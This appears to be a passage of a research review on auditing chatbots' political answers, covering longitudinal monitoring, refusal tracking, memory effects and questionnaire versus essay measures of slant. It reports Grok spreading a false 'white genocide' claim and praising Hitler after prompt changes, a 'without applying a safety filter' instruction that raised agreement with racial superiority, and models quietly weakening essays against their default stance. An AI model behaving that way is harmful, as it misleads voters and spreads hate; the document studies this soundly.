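An evaluator should report coverage, the share of questions a system answers, alongside accuracy. Suppose voters ask 100 questions. A restricted system answers 60 and gets 58 right, while a general chatbot answers all 100 and gets 85 right. About 3% of the restricted system's answers are wrong, compared with 15% of the general chatbot's, but the general chatbot gives 27 more correct answers. For voting advice, the restricted system still seems the better choice, because voters know to look elsewhere when they get no answer, but usually not when they get a wrong one.

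A voting aid can recover some of the lost coverage by keeping the published formula for matching and using a chatbot only to explain the statements. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that people who do not understand a Wahl-O-Mat statement click an answer at random. In his team's study, participants without a university education were more likely to enjoy using a chatbot and to feel better informed afterwards. Evaluators would still have to check the explanations for slant, since a phrase like "working capital" could change a voter's answer on the wealth tax, and the formula would then match the voter to the wrong party.

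## Monitoring chatbots whose political answers change

Testing a voting aid before launch shows how it behaves at that time, but the developer can change it the next day. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that voting information from Democracy Works was live in ChatGPT across the United States. Error rates that researchers had measured in June therefore described an older product. Google had likewise switched to bare lists of links partway through States United's second test.

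Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers should rely less on one-off audits, which involve sending controlled queries to a system from outside and analysing the answers. They call for longitudinal monitoring, which means asking the same questions at short intervals over a long period and keeping every answer.

### Dynamic, ephemeral, embedded, personalized

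Metaxa and Engler base their case on four attributes of language models, the first of which is that outputs are dynamic. Random variation between runs threatens reliability. Changes in the retrieved pages threaten external validity, as do changes to models and system prompts, which developers do not always announce. Even a perfectly reliable result from June may therefore not hold in October.

Outputs are also short-lived. Google's AI summaries disappear when the user closes the page, and nobody can find out how a chatbot would have answered a question last month unless someone asked it then. This mainly threatens predictive validity. A political scientist who wants to know in 2027 whether wrong deadlines reduced turnout in Ohio will need the answers that voters received in October 2026.

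Models are part of larger products. Filters screen questions and answers, and a phone may run a smaller model than the website does. A test of the model alone may therefore have poor external validity for the product.

Finally, chatbots personalize their answers. OpenAI introduced a memory feature for ChatGPT in 2024 and its main competitors followed, so a result from a blank account may not hold for a user with a long history. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton, measured the effect of memory in the last four days before the midterms. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension asked each question four times in the user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models rated the slant of each answer from −3 (Democratic)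 to +3 (Republican) without being told whether memory was on.

Two answers differ somewhat even with the same memory setting, so the researchers subtracted that difference from the difference between answers with and without memory. The remaining difference was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and on average memory moved answers slightly towards the user's party. A few answers changed much more. For example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found only 2 outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on.

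### AI Watchman

Metaxa also helped to build AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals by models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched each topic to about ten Wikipedia pages, 3,121 in all, and used a fixed version of each page. The system sends a model "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page. Voters would not type this, but it keeps the content constant, and because an encyclopedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is probably due to the subject.

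Metaxa and Engler describe the queries as weekly, but in the 2025 paper only OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags harmful text, was queried every week. The language models were queried every two weeks because each round took about ten days.

AI Watchman counts a refusal when the model returns an error code or uses a phrase from a list, such as "I can't repeat". Dai and colleagues compiled the list by reading each model's first round of answers. If a model rejects a page as too long, the system tries again with the first 19,000 characters and counts a refusal if the model refuses again. It does not count answers that fail to comply without an explicit refusal. For example, when asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek instead produced one describing the island as an "inalienable part of China".

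These rules affect the comparison between models. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages and GPT-5 only 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited length, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those, the rates are almost the same:

GPT-4.1: 3.9% × 0.302 ≈ 1.2%

GPT-5: 1.2% × 0.948 ≈ 1.1%

Length may sometimes not be the real reason for a refusal, though. GPT-4.1 declined to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs on the grounds that it was too long, yet it repeated a longer page in more than 380 instances across all the rounds.

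*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) divides non-answers more finely, into error messages, canned messages that replace the model's answer, and refusals that the model generates. The first two suggest a filter around the model, while generated refusals come from the model's training and can vary at random. Tracking the three separately would make it easier to tell where a change came from.

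#### Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The war in Gaza and talks about a ceasefire were in the news at the time. In the first days of September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Texas legislators were then debating a bill to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication, and passed it on 3 September.

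These percentages represent very few pages. The rise for GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The rise for Israel probably came from about four. If four pages changed and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight.

Dai and colleagues repeated some of the abortion prompts 100 times with GPT-4.1. The model explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used as a control. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. If the refusal rate had always been 75%, the chance of even two rounds in a row without a refusal would have been only one in 16. The rise in refusals on abortion was therefore probably real, as Dai and colleagues conclude.

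Even a real rise in refusals does not prove that OpenAI changed its policy. OpenAI announced nothing, and a routine update could have caused refusals on borderline pages. On Israel, neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint became stricter, which is evidence against a company-wide rule, although OpenAI may have been testing a change on one model. The timing is weak evidence because Israel and abortion are in the news almost every week, so nearly any jump would coincide with some event. AI Watchman also dates answers by when a batch finishes, so it cannot link them to a particular day's news. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their earlier level a week later, which could mean either a brief policy or an accident. OpenAI's internal records would show which, but outsiders cannot see them.

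### Four months of the 2024 campaign

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) ran the study reported in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 ways, for instance with "I am a Democrat" in front. They put most of these to 12 models nearly every day and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*.

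The researchers chose the questions to separate causes of change. The campaign should not affect the answers to some questions, such as how the election process works, but could affect others, such as which controversies surround a candidate. Another 32 questions, on subjects such as mathematics and medicine, had nothing to do with elections. Eight of the models had no web access, so news could not directly explain a change in their answers.

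To compare so many free-form answers, Cen and colleagues used a program that turns each answer into 384 numbers representing its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from that model's average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in this distance suggests that something in the system has changed, but it doesn't show whether the answers became better or worse.

Cen and colleagues found jumps on three dates. The one on 2 October affected only GPT-4o, which OpenAI had just moved to a newer version. They could not explain the jumps on 3 and 24 September. The changes in wording were slight. Before 3 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered a question about vote shares by saying Kamala Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee, and afterwards it said the nominees were not confirmed. Both statements were out of date, as expected from a model without web access.

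The September 3 jump appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Two competitors are unlikely to update their models on the same day, and Cen and colleagues had requested a fixed version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model that day, so a change in their own software seems at least as likely a cause as model updates. But Gemini did not shift, and neither did answers about the election process.

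The study's settings caused some other apparent changes. To save money, Cen and colleagues cut off answers after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and models with web search often reached that limit before answering the question. This happened to more of GPT-4o's answers from mid-October, which may explain another jump. Answers also varied from day to day at temperature zero, for reasons nobody could identify.

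It is also hard to determine what a model "thinks" about an election. Many models declined to predict the winner but did forecast exit polls. Cen and colleagues worked out which candidate's supporters were most typical of all voters according to each forecast. The same model's forecasts implied a win for Harris on some questions and a win for Donald Trump on others. A monitor that followed one of these questions could easily report a belief that the model's other answers contradict.

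### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim, in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that one of these conversations began when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish its system prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

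Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Grok then praised Hitler and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online, according to AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025). It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line the following Tuesday, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

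xAI's apology blamed different instructions. It said that an update had brought back a set of outdated ones, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison (2025) quotes the lines that xAI identified by experiment. One told Grok to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering, and another to reply "just like a human". Both accounts may be partly right, but outsiders could not check, because they had no way to run the bot on X with one line removed.

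A test on 13 May could not have caught the first episode, however many questions it included, because the instruction did not yet exist. A later test of the underlying model through xAI's developer interface would probably have missed it too, since the change was in the prompt of the bot on X. Monitoring the live bot can catch an episode only if a query is sent while it lasts. With one query every 14 days, or 336 hours, the chance of sending one during a 16-hour episode is 16 ÷ 336, or about 5%. With daily queries, the chance is 16 ÷ 24, or about 67%.

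The choice of questions also matters. A test with only political questions would not have included baseball statistics. The July posts seem to have depended partly on the tone of the posts Grok was answering, so a test with only polite questions might have missed them.

### Telling a real change from chance

The simplest way to avoid mistaking random variation for a change is to repeat each question. Suppose a model refuses a question 75% of the time and its behavior stays the same. If a monitor asks the question once in each of two rounds, there is a 37.5% chance (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) that it will record a refusal in one round and an answer in the other. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repetitions. With 20, the margin of error for this question is about ±19 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a refusal rate of 75% from 0% but not from 60%.

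Control questions help to rule out causes that repeating a question cannot. If refusals rise by 20 percentage points on abortion and by 18 on control questions about skilled workers and gardening, the model has probably become stricter about everything, or the monitor's software has broken.

A monitor that tracks hundreds of topics will also raise many false alarms. Suppose it tracks 320 topics, of which 300 have not changed and 20 have. It tests each topic at the 5% level, so an unchanged topic triggers an alarm one time in twenty. It detects 80% of real changes.

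False alarms: 300 × 0.05 = 15

Real changes detected: 20 × 0.80 = 16

Nearly half of the 31 alarms are false. If the monitor runs every two weeks, the 300 unchanged topics will produce about 390 false alarms a year. For many of them, a journalist will be able to find a news event that seems to explain the supposed change.

A strict correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of topics. With 320 topics, the threshold for each becomes 0.05 ÷ 320, or about 0.00016. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but misses many smaller changes. It is often better to treat alarms as leads and test those topics again with new answers. On average, fewer than one of the 15 false alarms would recur in a second test at the 5% level, while about 13 of the 16 real changes would. Dai and colleagues followed up the abortion alarm in much this way, and their 100 repetitions are better evidence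 than the original jump. Israel showed a striking rise, but it was one of 421 topics, and they did not report similar repetitions for it.

### Fixing what the agent finds

When a chatbot with web search changes its answer, the cause may be the model, its memory, its instructions or the web. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework that lets researchers vary one of these while holding the others constant. TRACE runs a model inside an open-source harness, the software that gives an AI agent its tools and instructions. The search tool returns results the researcher chose in advance, and TRACE records everything the model receives.

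Hagar tested whether one remembered sentence about a user affects which sources an agent cites. The questions came from the LLM Election Observatory, a project that is collecting models' answers about the 2026 midterms. Some closely resemble questions that Cen and colleagues asked in 2024, such as what the repercussions of the election will be. For each of five questions, Hagar assembled ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and one that promoted a falsehood or conspiracy theory. Six models answered each question ten times under each of ten memory conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials.

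A memory that the user likes a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A memory that the user is a Republican moved the sources to the right by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about election integrity raised citations of the misleading articles by 6.3 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 5.5 the share rose from 24% to 54%, while OpenAI's models never cited those articles. A memory about a houseplant, included as a placebo, had no detectable effect. All the effects above remained statistically significant after Hagar corrected for making seven main comparisons.

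Because the questions and search results were identical, the memory must have caused the differences. The same method would help with monitoring. If a researcher reruns the experiment in six months with the same articles and the answers change, changes on the web cannot be the reason.

Fixed search results also hide some ways memory could matter. A real agent that remembers the user is a Republican might search for different words and so find different pages. Commercial memories are longer and messier than one sentence, and companies add instructions that Hagar's harness lacks. Hagar accepts that the findings may not carry over to commercial products.

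The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial difference in the sources that ChatGPT used with memory on and off. This is compatible with the large effects of explicit memories that Hagar found, because few people tell ChatGPT which newspaper they like just before asking about politics. But it suggests that those effects are a poor guide to the average user's experience. The Princeton audit found a small slant but cannot show which part of ChatGPT caused it.

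### Cost and access

At 2025 prices, one round of AI Watchman cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300, with each page tried once. Trying every page 20 times would raise that to between $224,000 and $286,000. Repeating only the topics that raise an alarm is much cheaper. In the example above, 20 repetitions of 31 topics would roughly triple the cost of a 320-topic round. Much of the expense comes from asking models to repeat long articles, so an election office with fifty short questions would pay far less. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482, on top of $11,300 in research credits from OpenAI and Google.

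Access is a bigger obstacle than money. Programming interfaces let researchers send thousands of identical queries, but they leave out much of the product. AI Watchman imitates ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the model or the moderation endpoint rejects it, but this omits the system prompt and memory. The Princeton researchers argue that audits through such interfaces, including the LLM Election Observatory's, often lack external validity. Cen and colleagues had considered testing the chatbots directly, but the companies limited the number of queries, and the team would have needed new accounts every day to keep earlier questions from influencing later answers.

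Researchers can now monitor consumer chatbots daily. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, a website that tracks what these chatbots tell voters, lists 274,931 responses. Responses from volunteers' own accounts come closest to what people see, but few people will let researchers use their accounts every day for a year. A sensible system would put a small set of questions to the live products every day, run larger tests through programming interfaces, and recruit volunteers at important moments. Metaxa and Engler also want legal protection for such work, because AI companies might sue researchers as some social media companies have done.

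Companies could make monitoring much easier by publishing a dated record of every change to their models and system prompts. Researchers could then check whether a jump in a chatbot's answers on 3 September followed an update. The record would have to cover the instructions actually in use, since an xAI update brought back outdated instructions two months after the company had promised to publish its prompts.

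## Measuring political slant with questionnaires and with realistic tasks

Monitoring can show that a chatbot's answers on abortion have changed, but showing which way they lean takes a separate measure. Researchers mostly use one of two methods. Some give a model a political questionnaire written for people. Others ask it for the kind of text that users request, such as a blog post, and score the text's stance. The two methods often give different results for the same model.

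### The Political Compass Test

The questionnaire researchers have used most is the Political Compass Test, a public website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts the answers into two scores between −10 and 10, one running from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Someone at (−5, −5) is in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart.

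The site does not publish its scoring rule, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 sets of random answers and worked out the weight of each answer from the resulting scores. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for the propositions that affect it, and the social score by an average of 0.47 points for those that affect it.

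On 31 of the 43 social propositions, agreement points in the same political direction, so a program that always chose "strongly disagree" regardless of content would land about 4.4 points from the centre of the social axis and appear to have firm views. A program that answered at random would on average land in the centre and appear moderate.

### What happens when a model has to choose

Before 2024, most researchers gave the test to a model by pasting in each proposition with its four options and requiring it to choose one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that used the test, 10 of which had prompts meant to force a choice. They then tested ten models of the time, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest, but the experiments exposed problems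 that any later questionnaire study must address.

When not forced to choose, Zephyr and three of the four GPT versions never picked an option, and even the most compliant model picked one only three-quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 answers without a valid choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were refusals. The test cannot record a two-sided answer, even though a developer may well want one.

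The researchers next added pressure to the prompt, such as "or I will lose my job". Some models then gave more valid answers, but the Llama 2 models stopped complying when the prompt mentioned bad consequences, and the GPT-4 versions hardly ever complied. So whether a model got a position on the chart depended partly on how it responded to pressure.

Small changes of wording also moved the results. Across ten versions of the opening question, GPT-3.5's scores ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), a bigger gap than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the site's 2020 chart. On 23 of the 62 propositions, it agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. All ten scores were still in the libertarian-left quarter, so the test identified the model's quarter fairly reliably but not its distance from the centre.

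Finally, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model for blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance on each proposition. On about a third of the propositions (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), each model mostly agreed when answering multiple-choice questions but mostly disagreed in its writing. Most of these changes were towards the right on economic questions and towards the libertarian side on social ones. But neither model went from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, so the models may have been less inclined to endorse a proposition in an essay, regardless of its political slant.

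Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should make "local" claims about a particular use, and test their robustness, rather than global claims about a model's values. For example, researchers could report that a model opposed rent control in most of the blog posts they requested, instead of calling the model left-wing.

### Three hundred versions of the test

A single prompt can give an unreliable measure of a model's political position, so researchers can average over many prompts. Debevc and colleagues did this with eight openly available models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each condition they tested, they drew 300 combinations of language, instructions, option order and other prompt features. In the main experiment, they read the probability each model gave to each of the four answers instead of having it write a response.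 They balanced the order and labels of the options so that a model that always picked the first option, or always picked "A", would score zero.

On average, the larger models landed on the libertarian left, and the smallest, Gemma 3 1B, landed near the centre. Its answers were left-leaning on half of the economic propositions and libertarian on half of the social ones, as chance would predict, so its central position does not reflect moderation. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 71% and 70%.

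Language was among the largest sources of variation, often shifting a position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instructions and the order of the options had detectable effects in every model except the smallest. The labels on the answers, such as capital letters or numbers, did too, with one exception on the social axis. In a version of the test in which models wrote an answer before choosing, an instruction to accept each premise "without applying a safety filter" moved social scores by 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end. The instruction also sharply raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority, which suggests that a model's position can partly reflect how readily it goes along with a prompt.

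Turning on Qwen's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a question before it answers, moved economic scores 0.33 points to the left on average. It also made social scores vary much less between prompts. But the two modes used different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the cause. A researcher who saw only the narrower spread might miss the shift in position and think the same position had been measured more precisely.

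Researchers disagree about what the language effects mean. Debevc and colleagues call them drift, because changing the language rarely changed where a model's answers under different political roles stood relative to each other. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, report a much bigger change, which they interpret as an ideological shift. GPT models came out libertarian-left in English and authoritarian-left in Pakistani languages. But the study collected only one response per statement, model and language, and it used the original test in English and a culturally adapted version in the other languages. The adapted statements could therefore have caused some of the shift. Giving the adapted version in English as well would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of the adaptation.

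#### From the chart to a classification task

A model's position on the chart matters more if it predicts what the model does in other tasks. Debevc and colleagues shifted models' positions a long way by telling them to adopt political roles. Gemma 3 12B went from −2.7 on the economic axis to +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire and to −7.4 as a Marxist. The researchers then gave the models similar roles in two classification tasks.

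In one task, models had to spot hate speech in 13,320 texts about ten groups. The choice of role typically changed the average probability of a "hate speech" verdict by 0.14 or less. That could matter to a content moderator, but the role did not dominate the results as it had on the questionnaire. In the other task, models judged whether each of 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of its subject. Accuracy fell by 9 to 12 percentage points under left, right, libertarian and authoritarian roles, and by less than 3 points under a centrist role.

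A strong role therefore made the second task harder regardless of its politics, and the role's political direction poorly predicted how much harder. Thirty topics are too few for finer comparisons. The experiment also tested only roles that researchers had imposed, so it does not show whether a model's default lean affects its classifications.

### Two other questionnaires

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) object that the Political Compass Test has little documentation and that some of its propositions are loaded or irrelevant, including one about astrology. They compared the test with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, on 11 models.

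They also started from a definition. Political scientists treat an ideology as a set of connected and stable ideas, so a model that supports both sides of a question should not count as biased. To test for this, the researchers used each statement in its original form, reworded, and reversed to express the opposite view. Combined with ten ways of asking, this made 30 prompts per statement. A second model classified the free-text answers. The score for each side of politics, and then for the model, is:

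score for a side = share of answers that agree − share that disagree

overall slant = (score for the right − score for the left) ÷ 2

Suppose a model agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%. Subtracting disagreement from agreement gives scores of 0.40 for the left and −0.20 for the right. Its slant is then (−0.20 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = −0.30, which is moderately left on a scale from −1 to 1. A model that agreed with everything would score (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0. This is a clear improvement on the Political Compass Test, which would give that model a strong social position.

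Faulborn and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions leaned left, while earlier versions without this training were close to neutral. GPT-4 was also near the centre. The Political Compass Test, one of the two instruments they used, exaggerated the slant of GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 agreed with a statement in one instrument that people who refuse to work should not expect support, and with a statement in the other that government should do more to provide for everyone. The models ranked similarly but not identically on the two instruments, with correlations of 0.60 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones.

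A survey that is valid for people needs new evidence of validity when a language model answers it. For instance, survey designers know how people's answers relate to their votes, but a model doesn't vote. The researchers also discarded about a third of the answers because the classifier was not confident enough about them, and these ambiguous answers may be the model's most balanced ones.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) had models predict politicians' answers instead of giving their own opinions. They used answers that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had given to the voting aid Smartvote. For each politician, they showed a model the answers to 60 questions and had it predict the answer to another. They then compared the average prediction with the real average. If 55% of the politicians agreed with a statement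 and the model gave "yes" an average probability of 70%, its bias on that statement would be +15 points.

The examples made results more stable. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, variation across 50 rewordings of a question fell from 30.1 points to 11.5. Examples with random answers instead of the politicians' real ones reduced it to 19.9, so just over half of the improvement came from showing the model what an answer looks like. For GPT-3.5, the real answers did no better than random ones.

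This method measures a different concept from the other questionnaires. A model could predict every Swiss politician's positions perfectly and still write slanted essays. Conversely, one version of the model OLMo scored as heavily biased against all seven statements tested because it answered "no" to everything, which is not evidence of its politics. Haller and colleagues accept that their score partly measures predictive skill. By this measure, GPT-3.5 leaned liberal, and the other models showed no consistent liberal or conservative bias.

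### IssueBench

Few users ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, but many ask it to write something. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built a test from such requests. They began with 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations with language models, and used filters and a classifier to find about 32,000 in English about politics. Software grouped these by subject, and the researchers chose 212 issues, from AI regulation to the Yugoslav Wars.

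Each issue appears in a neutral, a positive and a negative framing, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". To get realistic requests, annotators took messages in which users had asked for help with writing and replaced the subject with a blank. They kept the users' spelling, so one template begins "write me a poeem about". This produced 3,916 templates. Combining everything gives

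212 issues × 3 framings × 3,916 templates = 2,490,576 prompts

The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, which still produced 636,000 prompts. A model then graded each text on a five-point scale from "only positive" to "only negative" about the issue, or marked it as a refusal. On 500 texts that people had also labelled, the grader almost never mistook support for opposition. It mostly erred by confusing "only positive" with "mostly positive", or "only negative" with "mostly negative".

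The final study covers ten models and finds that consistent stances are common, that the models are very similar, and that all of them are closer to Democratic than Republican voters on a subset of issues. An earlier version, by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), gives detailed results for eight models from late 2024. With neutral framing, most of GPT-4o-mini's texts on an issue received the same rating for 180 of the 212 issues. The model was consistently balanced on 69 of these, positive on 67 and negative on 44. Almost everyone would want some of these stances, such as the negative one on domestic violence. Others were on contested subjects, such as the model's consistent support for gender-inclusive language.

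Users could usually get the stance they asked for. GPT-4o-mini wrote positively about 167 issues and negatively about 197 when asked to. However, it often added unrequested points from the other side, and the more positive it was about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a wholly negative text. A user who argues against the model's default may therefore get a weaker essay, even though the model has complied.

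The models differed most clearly on China. Qwen, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China's political system than the others were. In a post about the final version, Röttger (2025) added that DeepSeek was closer to Qwen on Chinese issues, while Grok resembled the other Western models.

#### How far the Democratic lean goes

For 20 of the issues, the 2025 version compared models with American visitors to iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. It scored the voters and the models' texts on each issue by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. The models' scores were on average about 0.3 from those of Democrats and 0.8 from those of Republicans, and they were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

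The scale does not distinguish divided opinion from balance. Voters had to answer yes or no, so a score near zero means they were split. A model can also score zero by writing only balanced essays. On the death penalty, Democrats scored −0.04 and the models scored about −0.5, which Röttger and colleagues describe as more extreme than either party. But a model would also score −0.5 if half of its texts were critical and half were balanced, and few readers would call that extreme.

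The wording of the issues may also affect the results. The issues on which GPT-4o-mini was most reliably balanced include "the ethics of abortion" and "the societal impact of AI", which are topics for discussion. Those on which it was most positive include "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions", which are goals. People asked to write a blog post about helping the homeless would mostly be positive too. Testing "the ethics of gender-inclusive language" alongside "the use of gender-inclusive language" would show how much the wording affects the stance.

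### A model that looks left-wing and balanced

Suppose a researcher tests an imaginary model's slant on taxing the rich in four ways.

| Request | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: "The rich should pay more tax" (20 wordings) | Agrees 18 times | When it has to choose, the model usually sides with higher taxes |
| Agree or disagree: "The rich already pay enough tax" (20 wordings) | Disagrees 17 times | The first result is not just a habit of agreeing |
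| "Write an essay about taxing the rich" (100 wordings) | 11 essays in favour, 80 balanced, 9 against | People who ask in this way usually get both sides |
| "Write an essay for" or "against" taxing the rich more (100 of each) | Adds opposing points to 10 essays for and 55 against | Opponents of higher taxes get less of what they asked for |

The first two results support the claim that the model picks the left-wing answer to this tax question when it must pick one. They don't show that it writes left-wing essays, and the third result shows that it mostly doesn't. But the third result doesn't establish that the model is neutral on tax, because the fourth reveals a slant that didn't appear with neutral requests. None of the four results is evidence about the model's slant on immigration.

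Which result matters depends on how the model will be used. The third is most relevant to a newspaper that wants first drafts of explanatory articles, and the fourth to a debating society. The first two are relevant to someone who wants the model to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Do models have stable political dispositions?

Such results could mean that the model has a stable left-wing disposition, which training to give balanced answers hides until a test rules such answers out. A reporter with strong political views can likewise write fair articles. Alternatively, the model may have no underlying disposition, only separate tendencies that it learned for different tasks.

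Supporters of the first view can point to how often studies find a slant in the same direction. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that so many studies agree that the bias must be real, and cites work on news summaries as well as questionnaires. *Large Means Left* (2025), which used the German Wahl-O-Mat, found a left-leaning bias in every model it tested. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the instruction changed how strongly the model answered much more than which side it took. On economic propositions, the share of "strongly" answers fell from 61% to 21%, while the share pointing left fell only from 71% to 64%.

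Counting studies exaggerates the support, though, because many of them repeat the same measurement. All 12 studies that Röttger and colleagues reviewed in 2024 tested some version of GPT-3.5 with the same questionnaire. If the questionnaire misrepresents that model, the 12 results provide little more evidence than one would.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) concludes that political expression depends on the interaction and is not a fixed property of the model. The study gave seven models the Political Compass Test while having them play characters from 200,000 invented descriptions. When the descriptions had no explicit political label, the largest models' positions covered up to 49% of the chart, compared with 14–35% for the smallest models. The changes between multiple-choice answers and essays in 2024 are also consistent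 with this conclusion.

A model that can adopt many personas may still have default positions, and most users do not begin by assigning it a persona. IssueBench also found that strong defaults are hard to change with instructions. However, these defaults concern particular issues, and a model could have two hundred of them without any common ideology behind them.

The evidence so far suggests that many models lean left by default on contested issues in more than one kind of task, but the size of the lean depends so heavily on the task that a single coordinate is a poor summary. It is still unclear whether one disposition produces these leans, because few studies have tested the same models on the same issues in several tasks.

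A study could test whether models have a general political disposition or only task-specific tendencies by measuring each model's lean on 100 issues in balanced multiple-choice questions, essays and news summaries. If there is a general disposition, a model's lean on 50 issues in the questionnaire should predict its lean on the other 50 in essays and summaries. If there are only task-specific tendencies, questionnaire answers should predict other questionnaire answers but little about the essays and summaries. The study would need models that differ politically, perhaps ones deliberately trained to do so, because the models in IssueBench were too similar for this comparison to show much. It should also check whether the models recognize the questionnaire as a test, since that could make results differ between tasks even if a disposition exists.

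An experiment on training would give more direct evidence about causes. Debevc and colleagues cite earlier work that traced political bias from training data to hate-speech detection. This supports the idea that a model has a general political disposition, but training on partisan text can change many things about a model at once. A researcher could instead train a model only to give right-wing answers to multiple-choice questions about tax, then ask it to write essays on immigration. If the essays also moved to the right, they would probably share a cause with the tax answers, but if they did not change, the model would have learned only to answer tax questions differently.

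## Tests of political neutrality by AI companies and governments

An AI developer has to decide how its model should handle political requests, whether or not the model has a stable political disposition. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a definition of good behaviour and a test for it, while the US government was adding neutrality requirements to its rules for buying AI. Their definitions differ enough that the same answer can count as neutral under one and biased under another.

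### Anthropic's paired prompts

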